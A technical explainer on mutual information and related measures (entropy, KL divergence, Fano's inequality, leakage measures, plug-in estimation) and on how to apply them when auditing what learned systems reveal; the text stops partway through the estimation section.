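# Mutual information as a measure of what one variable reveals about another, and its use in auditing learned systems

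## What mutual information measures

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Its usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a single toss of a fair coin. The mutual information between two unrelated variables is zero, while the mutual information between a variable and an exact copy of it equals all the uncertainty in that variable. Engineers use it to work out how much data a noisy line can carry, and statisticians use it to measure dependence between variables. In machine learning, it is also a tool for auditing learned systems, which are programs that get their behaviour from training data rather than from rules a person wrote. For instance, an auditor may want to know how much a neural network's internal activity reveals about the sex of the patient whose scan it is processing,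 or how much a model's parameters still reveal about individual records in its training data.

Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, introduced the quantity in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* to measure how much of a message gets through when noise corrupts the signal. He called it the rate of transmission. Robert Fano, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, later named it "mutual information." Shannon set meaning aside, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." The measure is still used this way, so a bit about tomorrow's weather counts the same as a bit about someone's medical history.

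### Entropy and the cost of a wrong model

Let X be a variable that takes different values with different probabilities, such as the result of a die roll. An outcome with probability p carries a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits: 1 bit if p is 1/2, 3 bits if p is 1/8, and nothing if the outcome was certain. Entropy, written H(X), is the average surprise over all the values x:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

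A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, because heads contributes 0.9 × 0.152 and tails 0.1 × 3.32. Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain. For a variable with n possible values, it reaches its maximum of log₂ n when all the values are equally likely.

Shannon required a measure of uncertainty to vary smoothly with the probabilities, to grow with the number of options when all are equally likely, and to give the same total whether a choice is made in one step or two. The last requirement is the most restrictive. For example, a choice among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 can be made by tossing a fair coin to decide between the most likely option and the other two, and then, half of the time, choosing between those two at odds of 2 to 1. The coin toss contributes 1 bit and the second choice contributes half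 of its 0.918 bits, for a total of 1.459 bits, which matches the entropy formula's result for the one-step choice. Shannon proved that no other formula meets all three requirements, apart from a change of unit, but he put little weight on the proof and wrote that the real justification for the definitions would lie in their implications.

The most tangible implication concerns storage. Shannon's example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If A becomes 0, B becomes 10, C becomes 110 and D becomes 111, a long message takes 1.75 binary digits per letter on average. The entropy of the source is also 1.75 bits, and no code can beat it. (With natural logarithms in place of base 2, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Machine-learning software often works in nats, so it pays to check before comparing two figures.)

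Now suppose that someone wrongly believes the four letters to be equally likely and gives each of them two binary digits. Messages then cost 2 bits per letter. This is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode outcomes that really follow a distribution P with a code built for another distribution Q:

cross-entropy = Σ p(x) log₂(1/q(x))

Cross-entropy is never less than the true entropy. The excess, here 0.25 bits per letter, is the KL divergence, after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler:

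D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

KL divergence measures how far Q is from P, but it is not an ordinary distance, because swapping the two distributions can change its value. If the real coin has two heads and the model is a fair coin, the divergence is 1 bit. If the real coin is fair and the model has two heads, the divergence is infinite, because the model gives tails zero probability.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It equals the average of the entropies of X for each value of Y, weighted by the probability of that value. The entropy of the pair is the uncertainty about Y plus this remaining uncertainty about X, so H(X,Y) = H(Y) + H(X|Y).

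### Three formulas for one number

Mutual information is the drop from one entropy to the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

In coding terms, as *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) has it, this is the average saving in bits when someone has to encode X and gets the value of Y for free. Substituting H(X,Y) − H(Y) for the conditional entropy gives an equivalent form in which X and Y play the same part:

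I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Writing the entropies out as sums and collecting the logarithms gives a KL divergence:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ]

Here p(x,y) is the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each pair of values, and p(x) and p(y) are the marginals, which give the probabilities of each variable's values alone. The joint distribution would equal p(x)p(y) if X and Y were independent. So mutual information is also the average number of extra bits per pair needed to encode X and Y as if they were independent.

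A small example shows all this at work. X is a fair bit, and Y is a copy of X that comes out wrong 10% of the time. The joint probabilities are:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| X = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Before Y is known, the uncertainty about X is 1 bit. Whichever value Y takes, X agrees with it with probability 0.9, so the uncertainty remaining once Y is known is that of the 90–10 coin, 0.469 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The result is the same in the other direction, since H(Y) is 1 bit and H(Y|X) is 0.469 bits.

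The remaining formulas give the same value. The joint entropy is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.45) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.05) = 1.469 bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits. For the KL form, each cell of the table would hold 0.25 if the variables were independent. The two diagonal cells contribute 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) = 0.763 and the two off-diagonal cells contribute 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) = −0.232, for a sum of 0.531.

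A 90% reliable copy of a fair bit carries less than 0.9 bits. Shannon gave the example of a line that sends 1000 fair bits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. The line carries 919 bits a second, a loss of 0.081 bits per symbol. Subtracting the ten wrong bits from the 1000 sent would give 990, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong, and locating them takes information too. The error from this method is larger when the line is so noisy that the output is unrelated to the input. Half the symbols still match by chance, so the method would give 500 bits a second for a line that carries no information.

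Auditors can make the same mistake with prediction accuracy. If 95% of patients in a dataset are healthy, a program that answers "healthy" every time is 95% accurate, but its answers have zero mutual information with the patients' condition.

### What correlation misses

The table for the noisy copy is symmetric, so finding the same number in both directions was a weak test of whether mutual information is always symmetric. An asymmetric example is more convincing, and it also shows how mutual information differs from the correlation coefficient. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be X squared.

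Correlation measures how well a straight line fits. Here the upward slope on the right cancels the downward slope on the left, so the correlation is exactly 0, even though X determines Y completely. Mutual information does detect the dependence. Y is 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, so H(Y) is 0.918 bits. Knowing X removes all uncertainty about Y, so the mutual information is also 0.918 bits.

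The calculation can also start from X. H(X) is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If Y is 0, then X must be 0. If Y is 1, which happens two-thirds of the time, X is equally likely to be −1 or 1, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. H(X|Y) is therefore 0.667 bits, and the mutual information is again 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits. That is all of the uncertainty about Y but only 58% of the uncertainty about X. When mutual information is reported as a fraction, the fraction, unlike the mutual information itself, depends on which entropy is in the denominator.

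*Measuring complexity* (2019) describes mutual information as a general correlation function that covers both linear and nonlinear dependence. But mutual information has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a variable that rises with another from one that falls with it. It also ignores the order and size of the values. Suppose a program should output 1, 2 or 3 to match its input. A program that always answers correctly has the same mutual information with the input as one that always turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1 and 3 into 2. If the inputs are equally likely, that value is 1.585 bits. The second program is never right, but anyone who knows its mapping can recover the input perfectly from its output.

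### Why it is never negative

The KL form gives the quickest proof that mutual information cannot fall below zero. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a chapter of lecture notes, does it in three lines for any two distributions P and Q. Write r for the ratio p(x)/q(x). The divergence is then

D(P‖Q) = Σ q(x) · r log₂ r

which is an average, with weights q(x), of the function r log₂ r. That function curves upward everywhere. For any such function, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average point, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. The average of r is Σ q(x) · p(x)/q(x), which is Σ p(x), or 1. At r = 1 the function is 1 × log₂ 1 = 0. So the divergence is at least 0. Because the curve has no straight stretch, the divergence can equal 0 only if r is the same for every x, and a constant ratio between two sets of probabilities that each add up to 1 must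 be 1. P and Q are then the same distribution.

Applying the result with the joint distribution as P and the product of the marginals as Q shows that mutual information is never negative, and that it is zero exactly when p(x,y) = p(x)p(y) for every pair, which is the definition of independence. Correlation, by contrast, can be zero even when the variables are dependent, as the example of the squares showed. It also follows that H(X|Y) never exceeds H(X), so learning Y cannot, on average, leave an observer more uncertain about X.

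### Single outcomes

Mutual information is an average over pairs of values. The logarithm inside the KL form, log₂[p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))], is the pointwise mutual information of a single pair, and it can be positive or negative. In the noisy-copy example it is 0.848 bits when the copy is right and −2.32 bits when the copy is wrong. A wrong copy misleads more than a right copy helps, but right copies are nine times as common, so the average is positive.

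Learning one particular value of Y can also increase the entropy of X. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* has a small example, easier to follow with a machine attached. A lamp is always on while the machine runs normally, and during a fault it is on or off at random with equal chances. Faults occupy 10% of the time. An observer who knows nothing about the machine's condition expects the lamp to be on with probability 0.95, an uncertainty of 0.286 bits. News of a fault raises this to a full bit, a "gain" of −0.714 bits. News that all is well removes the uncertainty entirely, a gain of 0.286. Weighted by how often each kind of news arrives, the gains average 0.186 bits, which is the mutual information. (The formulas printed with the original example do not quite follow from its probabilities, though the conclusion about the sign is right.)

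Another reasonable way to score a single piece of news is by how far it moves the observer's probabilities. This score is the KL divergence from the old probabilities for the lamp to the new ones, which is 1.20 bits for a fault and 0.074 bits for normal running. These values also average 0.186 bits, but neither can be negative. Anyone who quotes a figure for a single outcome therefore has to state which score it is, because the two scores for a fault have opposite signs.

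*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* treats the negative values as a defect that conflicts with the everyday idea of information. For individual objects, it prefers a measure based on the length of the shortest program that produces them. This algorithmic mutual information does not go negative, and *Algorithmic information theory* gives a theorem that its average comes close to Shannon's quantity. But no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given object, so Shannon's averaged, probabilistic quantity remains the natural choice for practical measurement.

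### Ceilings, additions and losses

Conditional entropy cannot be negative for discrete variables, so I(X;Y) is at most H(X) and, by symmetry, at most H(Y). It equals H(X) exactly when Y determines X. A yes-or-no attribute can therefore share at most 1 bit with any other variable, and if the attribute splits 95 to 5, the maximum is 0.286 bits. A measurement of 0.25 bits may be close to the maximum or far below it, depending on the attribute.

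Auditors often need to know what a variable reveals to someone who already knows something else. TU Berlin's *Mutual Information*, part of an online textbook, defines conditional mutual information as

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

The conditional mutual information of X and Y given Z is their mutual information computed separately for each value of Z and then averaged. Conditioning can lower or raise mutual information. Two noisy copies of the same fair bit, each wrong 10% of the time with independent errors, agree 82% of the time and share 0.320 bits. Given the original bit, they share nothing, because only their independent errors remain. Conditioning raises mutual information in the case of a record that shows only whether two fair coin tosses match. The record alone has zero mutual information with either coin, but given one coin, it reveals the other completely, which is one full bit.

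The chain rule adds such contributions up. What two variables together reveal about a third is what one of them reveals alone, plus what the other reveals to someone who already has the first:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁)

With more variables, the sum continues in the same way. For the two noisy copies, the first reveals 0.531 bits about the original and the second adds 0.211, for a total of 0.742. The second adds less than half of what it would reveal alone because the first already provides much of the same information.

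The order changes each variable's share but not the total. If the target is the record of whether the two coins match, the coin counted first gets 0 bits and the other gets 1. A claim that a variable "contributes" some number of bits is meaningless unless the claimant specifies what the observer already knew.

By the data processing inequality, if Z is computed from Y by a procedure, random or not, that has no separate access to X, then Z can reveal no more about X than Y does, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The proof uses the chain rule to expand I(X;Y,Z), the information that Y and Z together give about X, in two ways. The first expansion is I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y), where the second term is zero because, once Y is known, Z adds only the procedure's own randomness. The other is I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), where the second term is at least zero. Since the two sums are equal, I(X;Y) is at least I(X;Z). Shannon proved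 the same result for receivers, showing that no operation on the received signal can increase the rate of transmission.

Copying the noisy copy again, with another 10% error rate, produces a result that disagrees with the original 18% of the time, because an error in only one step leaves a wrong value, while errors in both steps cancel. The mutual information with the original falls from 0.531 to 0.320 bits.

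The inequality applies only if the procedure has no source of information about X other than Y. A program that also queries a database about X may well end up with more information about X than Y contained. The inequality also concerns how much information a variable contains, regardless of how hard it is to extract. Processing cannot add information, but it can make the information far easier for a limited predictor to extract, which is why some audits measure usable information instead.

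When a procedure is reversible, the inequality applies in both directions, so mutual information doesn't change. Examples include renaming categories, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit and multiplying a list of numbers by an invertible matrix. This property is called invariance under one-to-one relabelling, and it is especially valuable for continuous variables.

### Continuous variables

For a continuous variable such as a length or a voltage, Shannon replaced the probabilities in the entropy formula with a probability density and the sum with an integral. The result, differential entropy, measures uncertainty relative to the unit of the scale, so changing the unit changes its value. Suppose a length is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 metre. In metres, its density is 1 throughout the range and its differential entropy is 0 bits. In centimetres, the density is 1/100 and the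 entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. In kilometres, the entropy is −9.97 bits, although our knowledge of the length is the same in all three cases. A nonlinear change of coordinates also shifts differential entropy, by the average logarithm of the local stretching.

Changing the unit of X shifts H(X) and H(X|Y) by the same amount, so their difference, the mutual information, does not change. The KL form also shows this, because stretching the axis of X divides the joint density and the marginal density of X by the same factor, leaving the ratio inside the logarithm unchanged. Shannon also preferred this form for continuous signals because the difference of entropies can be infinity minus infinity in cases where the integral is still meaningful.

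An appendix to Shannon's paper gives a single definition of mutual information that covers every case, including a discrete variable paired with a continuous one. If we divide the range of each variable into cells and treat the cells as discrete values, we can compute the mutual information of the resulting table. Dividing the cells further never lowers this value, and the mutual information of the original variables is the limit it approaches as the cells shrink. The limit can be infinite. If X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y is an exact copy, 2 equal cells per variable give 1 bit, 1024 give 10 bits, and the value grows without bound as the cells shrink. Adding any noise with a smooth density and limited spread to Y makes the mutual information finite.

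For the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution there is a simple formula. Shannon computed the differential entropy of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ as log₂(σ√(2πe)). Suppose that X and Y are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. Once Y is known, X is still Gaussian, but its standard deviation shrinks to σ√(1 − ρ²). Subtracting the two entropies removes everything except the shrinkage:

I(X;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

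| Correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 |

Each bit of mutual information halves the spread of the error that remains when predicting X from Y. At a correlation of 0.9, that error has 0.44 times the standard deviation of X, slightly less than half, so the mutual information is about 1.2 bits. The table also shows that a correlation of 0.5, which many fields would regard as strong, amounts to only a fifth of a bit.

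Coarse measurement loses much of this information. When the correlation is 0.9, the signs of the two Gaussian variables agree 86% of the time and share 0.41 bits, about a third of what the full values share. Keeping only the signs divides each variable's range into two of Shannon's cells, and by the data processing inequality, this cannot increase the mutual information.

Correlation is easier to estimate from samples than mutual information, and when X is Gaussian, the Gaussian formula converts it into a lower bound on the mutual information, whatever the distribution of Y. This is because the best straight-line prediction of X from Y leaves an error with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ²), and Shannon showed that no distribution with a given standard deviation has more entropy than the Gaussian. When X is not Gaussian, the formula can exceed the true mutual information. For example, the fair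 bit and its noisy copy have a correlation of 0.8, for which the formula gives 0.74 bits, but the true value, calculated from the table of probabilities, is 0.531 bits.

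## Framing the question: which variables, what is held fixed, and how many bits would matter

Mutual information is defined for a joint distribution, but an auditor starts with only a system and a concern about it, and has to specify the distribution. The auditor must decide what varies, what the observer already knows, and how many bits would be cause for concern. Changing any of these choices can completely change the audit's conclusion.

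### What varies

A trained network's weights are a fixed list of numbers. A list that could not have been different has zero entropy, so it shares 0 bits with everything, including the data that produced it. The same is true of a single policy, the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. Asking how many bits a network contains about something therefore only makes sense once the auditor specifies what could have been different.

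An auditor can keep the network fixed and draw its inputs at random, so that its activations and outputs vary. With continuous inputs and a deterministic network, the mutual information can then be infinite. The auditor can instead draw the environment from a prior, so that the best policy varies with it. To measure what the weights retain from the training data, the auditor has to imagine drawing a new training set and training again. These are different experiments, so the mutual information in one can't be inferred from the mutual information in another.

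Even with a fixed network and random inputs, the mutual information depends on how common each input is. Suppose a program reports whether a person has some attribute and is wrong 10% of the time, whoever the person is. If half of the people have the attribute, this is equivalent to the earlier noisy copy of a fair bit, and the report reveals 0.531 bits. If only 5% have it, 14% of the reports are positive and the entropy of the report is 0.584 bits. Subtracting the 0.469 bits of noise leaves 0.115 bits, even though the program is the same.

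The mutual information between a trigger and a program's answer depends on how often the trigger appears. Suppose a program gives a peculiar answer exactly when its input contains a certain phrase, and one input in a thousand contains it. The answer completely reveals whether the phrase is present, but the mutual information is only 0.011 bits because the phrase is so rare. On a test set where half the inputs contain the phrase, it is 1 bit.

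An auditor can avoid choosing an input distribution by taking the largest mutual information that any distribution can produce, which Shannon called the capacity of the channel. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) treats a computer system as a channel whose input is the secret, and equates worst-case leakage with capacity. In *Quantifying causal influences* (2012), Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues describe mutual information as a measure of actual influence and capacity as a measure of potential influence. They prefer mutual information because capacity can depend on inputs that rarely appear in the data. That objection is weaker when an auditor can feed the system any input. The usual distribution is right for a question about ordinary use, but capacity is safer if the users may change or someone may learn the phrase.

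The auditor also has to say how much the observer sees. One report with a 10% error rate reveals 0.531 bits about an evenly split attribute, but five such reports with independent errors together reveal 0.957 bits. A per-answer figure can therefore understate how much a system reveals to people who question it repeatedly.

### What the observer already knows

If A and B are independent fair coin tosses recorded as bits, then Y = A XOR B is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A alone reveals 0 bits about Y, but 1 bit to someone who already knows B. Similarly, a message encrypted with a one-time random key reveals nothing about the original until it is combined with the key, which recovers the original in full. An auditor who checks a system's outputs one at a time and finds 0 bits about a secret in each can therefore miss that two outputs together reveal it.

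Conditioning can also lower mutual information, as it did for the two noisy copies of one bit. If the copies are exact, their mutual information is 1 bit, but it falls to 0 bits when we condition on the original.

Conditional mutual information measures what an output reveals to an observer who already knows the variables being conditioned on, so it is not automatically more careful than the unconditional figure. An auditor concerned with what a stranger could learn from a system's output should condition only on what strangers know. If the concern is a clerk with access to the customer's file, the auditor should also condition on the file.

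Auditors also condition on a variable to test an innocent explanation. Suppose a model's loan decisions share some information with the applicants' sex, and the lender replies that the model only looks at income, which differs between the sexes. The mutual information between decision and sex, given income, tests that reply. But conditioning can also hide a real influence. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a variable X that is a copy of Z and strongly influences Y. Z already determines X, so the mutual information between X and Y given Z is 0 however strong the influence. In the loan example, if some field in the file reproduces the applicant's sex, conditioning on the whole file gives 0 bits even for a model that decides on sex alone.

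Conditioning can also happen by accident, through the selection of cases. Suppose a machine has two independent faults, each present half the time, and an alarm that sounds if at least one is present. Across all cases, the mutual information between the faults is zero. Among cases with an alarm, it is 0.25 bits, because if one fault is absent, the other must be present. Someone who studies only the cases with an alarm may mistake this dependence for a property of the machine.

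### Why the figure has no direction

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which variable influences the other. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) calls this the symmetry puzzle, since a channel may run only from X to Z, yet Z gives as much information about X as X gives about Z. The value for the backward direction describes a hypothetical channel from Z to X that would produce the same probabilities. Mutual information depends only on the joint probabilities, which can be identical whether X produces Z, Z produces X, or a third variable produces both.

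Finding out which variable affects the other requires an intervention. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) defines causal information gain as the uncertainty about Y minus the average uncertainty about Y that remains when an experimenter sets X. When a coin toss sets the input of the noisy copy, the causal information gain for the output is 0.531 bits. Overwriting the output doesn't change the input, so the gain in that direction is 0. The experimenter still has to choose a distribution, in this case how often to use each setting of X.

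Janzing and colleagues argue that if X influences Y and nothing else connects them, the strength of the influence should equal their mutual information. An auditor who generates inputs with a random number generator meets this condition, and can treat the mutual information between input and output as the strength of the influence. The auditor can't do this with logs of ordinary use, because users' circumstances may affect both what they ask and what happens afterwards. Even a randomised test can miss an influence if it varies only one input. In the XOR example, setting A leaves Y at even odds unless the experimenter also holds B fixed.

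### Redundancy and synergy

When two sources inform an observer about the same target, it is natural to ask how much of the information they have in common and how much exists only in the combination. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the total into four parts, a scheme now called partial information decomposition. Redundancy, R, is what either source provides alone. Each source may also have unique information, U, that the other lacks. Synergy, S, is what only the two together provide. The parts have to satisfy:

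I(A;Y) = R + U_A

I(B;Y) = R + U_B

I(A,B;Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S

These three equations have four unknowns, so ordinary mutual information does not determine the split. It determines only the difference S − R, which equals the amount A reveals given B minus the amount A reveals alone. This difference can be small even when S and R are both large.

| Case | A alone (bits) | A, given B (bits) | S − R |
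|---|---|---|---|
| Y is A XOR B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and Y are copies of one bit | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both patterns together | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, A and B each consist of a common bit and a private bit, and Y consists of the common bit and the XOR of the private ones. The 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy cancel, so the difference is 0, as it would be if there were neither.

Completing the split requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree about which one to use. For each possible value of the target, Williams and Beer take the information from whichever source provides less about that value, then average these minimums. Their definition never produces negative parts, but it can assign redundancy to sources that are independent of each other. Suppose the target is a pair of independent fair bits, where one source is the first bit and the other is the second.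 Each source provides 1 bit about every value of the target, so the redundancy under this definition is 1 bit.

Better definitions may not solve the problem. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved that three properties of ordinary mutual information cannot all hold in a decomposition, though any two can. The properties are parts that are never negative, a chain rule for targets with several components, and invariance to relabelling. Their proof again uses XOR. The sources are A and B, and the target is the pair (A, X), where X is A XOR B. Applying the chain rule to A first gives a total redundancy of 0, because B reveals nothing about A and, once A is known, source A adds nothing about X. Applying it to X first gives 1 bit, because neither source alone reveals anything about X but, once X is known, each determines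 A completely. The redundancy therefore depends on the order in which the target's two components are listed.

For three or more sources, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, construct two systems in which all the parts match but the total mutual information differs. They conclude that no choice of definition can fix this, because the problem is in the scheme for listing the parts. An auditor can avoid the dispute by reporting what each source reveals alone and what they reveal together, since nobody disputes those figures. Anyone who claims "0.3 bits of synergy" needs to name the definition they used.

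### From bits to errors

Deciding whether 1 bit, or 0.01, is a lot requires translating it into something people care about, such as how often an observer can guess correctly. Fano's inequality sets a minimum error rate. The derivation in *Quantum information theory* needs only the chain rule. Suppose that X has k possible values, that an observer guesses X from Y, and that the guess is wrong with probability P. Let E record whether the guess was wrong. The joint uncertainty about E and X, given Y, expands in two ways:

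H(E,X|Y) = H(X|Y) + H(E|X,Y)

H(E,X|Y) = H(E|Y) + H(X|E,Y)

The term H(E|X,Y) is zero, because anyone who knows both X and Y can tell whether the guess was wrong. H(E|Y) is at most h(P), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P. That leaves H(X|E,Y). After a correct guess there is no uncertainty about X, and after a wrong one, which happens with probability P, there are k − 1 values left and so at most log₂(k − 1) bits. Since the two expansions are equal,

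H(X|Y) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(k − 1)

If a system's output reveals 1 bit about which of ten equally likely classes is correct, it reduces the uncertainty from 3.32 bits to 2.32. By Fano's inequality, anyone guessing the class from that output will be wrong at least about 42% of the time. Without the output, they would be wrong 90% of the time.

How close users can get to the minimum error rate of 42% depends on which bit the system reveals. A system that names the right class 58% of the time, and otherwise names one of the other nine at random, reveals 1 bit and reaches that minimum. A system that reveals only whether the class is among the first five or the last five also reveals 1 bit, but its users are still wrong 80% of the time. Fano's inequality gives only a lower bound on the error rate, which rules out accurate guessing when information is scarce but doesn't guarantee it when information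 is plentiful.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, also give a simpler bound for k equally likely values, P ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ k, with I in bits. In the ten-class example it gives a minimum error of 40%, which is close enough for most purposes. For a yes-or-no attribute this bound is useless because it is never above zero, so they advise using the exact form. With an even split and 0.1 bits, the exact form gives a minimum error of 31.6%, so an observer could be right at most 68.4% of the time.

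Pinsker's inequality is handier for small leaks, and it does not need equally likely values. It limits how much two distributions can disagree about any event: the two probabilities differ by at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence in nats. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution and the one in which X and Y are independent. Let the event be a correct guess. If Y were independent of X, no guesser could beat the accuracy of always naming the most common value, so, with I in bits,

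accuracy ≤ accuracy of the best blind guess + 0.59 √I

Because the bound scales with the square root of the mutual information, even a small value can allow a noticeable gain in accuracy. At 0.01 bits, accuracy could still rise by up to 5.9 percentage points, and cutting the information a hundredfold, to 0.0001 bits, lowers the limit only tenfold. An auditor who wants to guarantee a gain of no more than 2 points has to show that the mutual information is below about 0.0012 bits. The bound becomes loose for larger values. In the ten-class example, it allows an accuracy of 69%, while Fano's inequality allows 58%.

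Accuracy is not always the right thing to protect, though. In the earlier example, 5% of people have the attribute and the report is wrong 10% of the time. A positive report raises the probability of the attribute from 5% to 32%. "No" is still the better guess, so the report provides 0.115 bits without improving accuracy. But the sixfold increase in probability may matter a great deal to a person whose insurer reads the report.

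### What an average hides

Suppose a system holds a random 20-bit secret. Once in 1,000 runs it prints the secret, and the rest of the time it prints something unrelated. The mutual information between the secret and the output is 20/1000, or 0.02 bits. A second system gives a hint about the secret's first bit on every run, and the hint is right 58.3% of the time. Its mutual information is also 0.02 bits. An attacker with one try at the whole secret has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success against the first system and about a 1 in 900,000 chance against the second, compared with about 1 in a million for a blind guess.

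Mutual information can rank two systems in the wrong order. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) discusses an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. Applied to a 64-bit secret, the example compares two programs. The first prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8 and prints 1 otherwise. The second always prints the first 9 binary digits. The mutual information between secret and output is 8.17 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second. Yet the first gives away the whole secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves 55 digits to guess.

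*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that the average suits Shannon's problem, in which a channel carries many symbols and only the total matters, but not an adversary who sees one output or a few. A million runs of the system that sometimes prints its secret, with a new secret each time, leak about 20,000 bits in total, but they do so by revealing about a thousand secrets in full. An auditor should at least report the largest amount that any single output reveals, here 20 bits, next to the average.

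### Worst-case measures

Researchers in quantitative information flow, the branch of computer security that measures leaks, have long argued over whether to replace Shannon's quantity. The main rival is min-entropy leakage, which assumes an adversary with a single guess. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) defines the vulnerability of a secret as the probability that the best guess is right. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which seeing the output raises this probability:

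min-entropy leakage = log₂ [ Σ_y max_x p(x)p(y|x) / max_x p(x) ]

For the secret that gets out once in 1,000 runs, the factor is about 1,050 and the leakage is 10.04 bits. For the hints about the first digit, the leakage is 0.22 bits. These figures match the danger to the secret far better than 0.02 bits for each. But a measure based on one guess at one secret doesn't cover other goals. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the analyst specify what the adversary gains from each guess, so the measure can cover an adversary who wants only part of the secret or a value near it, or who has several tries.

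An auditor often doesn't know what the adversary wants. Issa and colleagues therefore define maximal leakage as the largest such factor, again as a logarithm, for any discrete quantity that depends on the secret. The formula turns out to be simple:

maximal leakage = log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y|x)

Maximal leakage depends on which secrets are possible but not on how likely they are, which removes one contestable choice, and it is never less than the mutual information. For the report on the 5% attribute, min-entropy leakage is 0 because the best guess about the attribute never changes, but maximal leakage is 0.848 bits. An example that gives this value is an adversary who wants to know which of 20 people the report describes, when exactly one of them has the attribute. The report raises the adversary's chance of naming the right person from 5% to 9%, a factor of 1.8, and log₂ 1.8 is 0.848.

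Maximal leakage still averages over outputs. Local differential privacy, a standard from privacy research, does not. It requires that no output be more than e^ε times as likely under one value of the secret as under another, for a stated ε. Expressing the largest such ratio as a base-2 logarithm allows a rough comparison with the other measures:

| System | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage | Maximal leakage | Largest ratio (log₂) |
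|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report with 10% errors, attribute in 50% of people | 0.531 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 3.17 |
| Same report, attribute in 5% of people | 0.115 | 0 | 0.848 | 3.17 |
| 20-bit secret, printed once in 1,000 runs | 0.02 | 10.04 | 10.04 | unlimited |
| 20-bit secret, weak hint on every run | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

The system that prints its secret fails local differential privacy for every ε, because it has zero probability of printing one secret when the actual secret is another. It would still fail if it printed the secret only once in a trillion runs. This strictness is a reason to use differential privacy when each person deserves protection whatever happens, but it is also why some researchers find the local version too pessimistic. A common relaxation allows a small probability δ of breaking the limit. The printing system would pass with δ set to 0.001, so δ has to be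 well below any rate of outright disclosure that the auditor would accept.

Worst-case measures also require more data. Issa and colleagues show that estimating maximal leakage from samples is feasible only with a known minimum probability for the rarest secret, and that the number of samples needed grows without limit as that minimum approaches zero. Testing can also miss a rare disclosure entirely. The system that prints its secret once per thousand runs on average has a 37% chance of never printing it in 1,000 test runs, and an auditor needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When the auditor can read the system's code or calculate its output probabilities directly, a worst-case measure is usually the better choice for secrets. When the auditor has only a sample of outputs, a low estimate of any of these measures is weak evidence that the system never reveals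 a secret.

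## Estimating mutual information from samples

The calculations so far used known probabilities. An auditor usually has only a sample of N pairs of values recorded from a system, and needs an estimator to approximate the mutual information. No estimator is accurate for every distribution. The right choice depends on how many values or dimensions the variables have, how much information they share and how large the sample is.

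### Counting in a table

The plug-in estimator counts how often each pair of values occurs, divides each count by the number of samples, N, and uses the resulting fractions in place of the true probabilities. It suits variables with few values, such as a yes-or-no attribute and a program's yes-or-no report.

On average, the result is too high. Suppose that X and Y are independent and each has ten equally likely values. The true mutual information is 0, and each of the table's 100 cells has a probability of 1%. In an actual sample, some cells get more than their share by chance and others get less, so the fractions don't quite fit the pattern of independence. Since mutual information is never negative, these chance deviations can only push the estimate up. If X has r values and Y has c, the average excess for independent variables is approximately

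bias ≈ (r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

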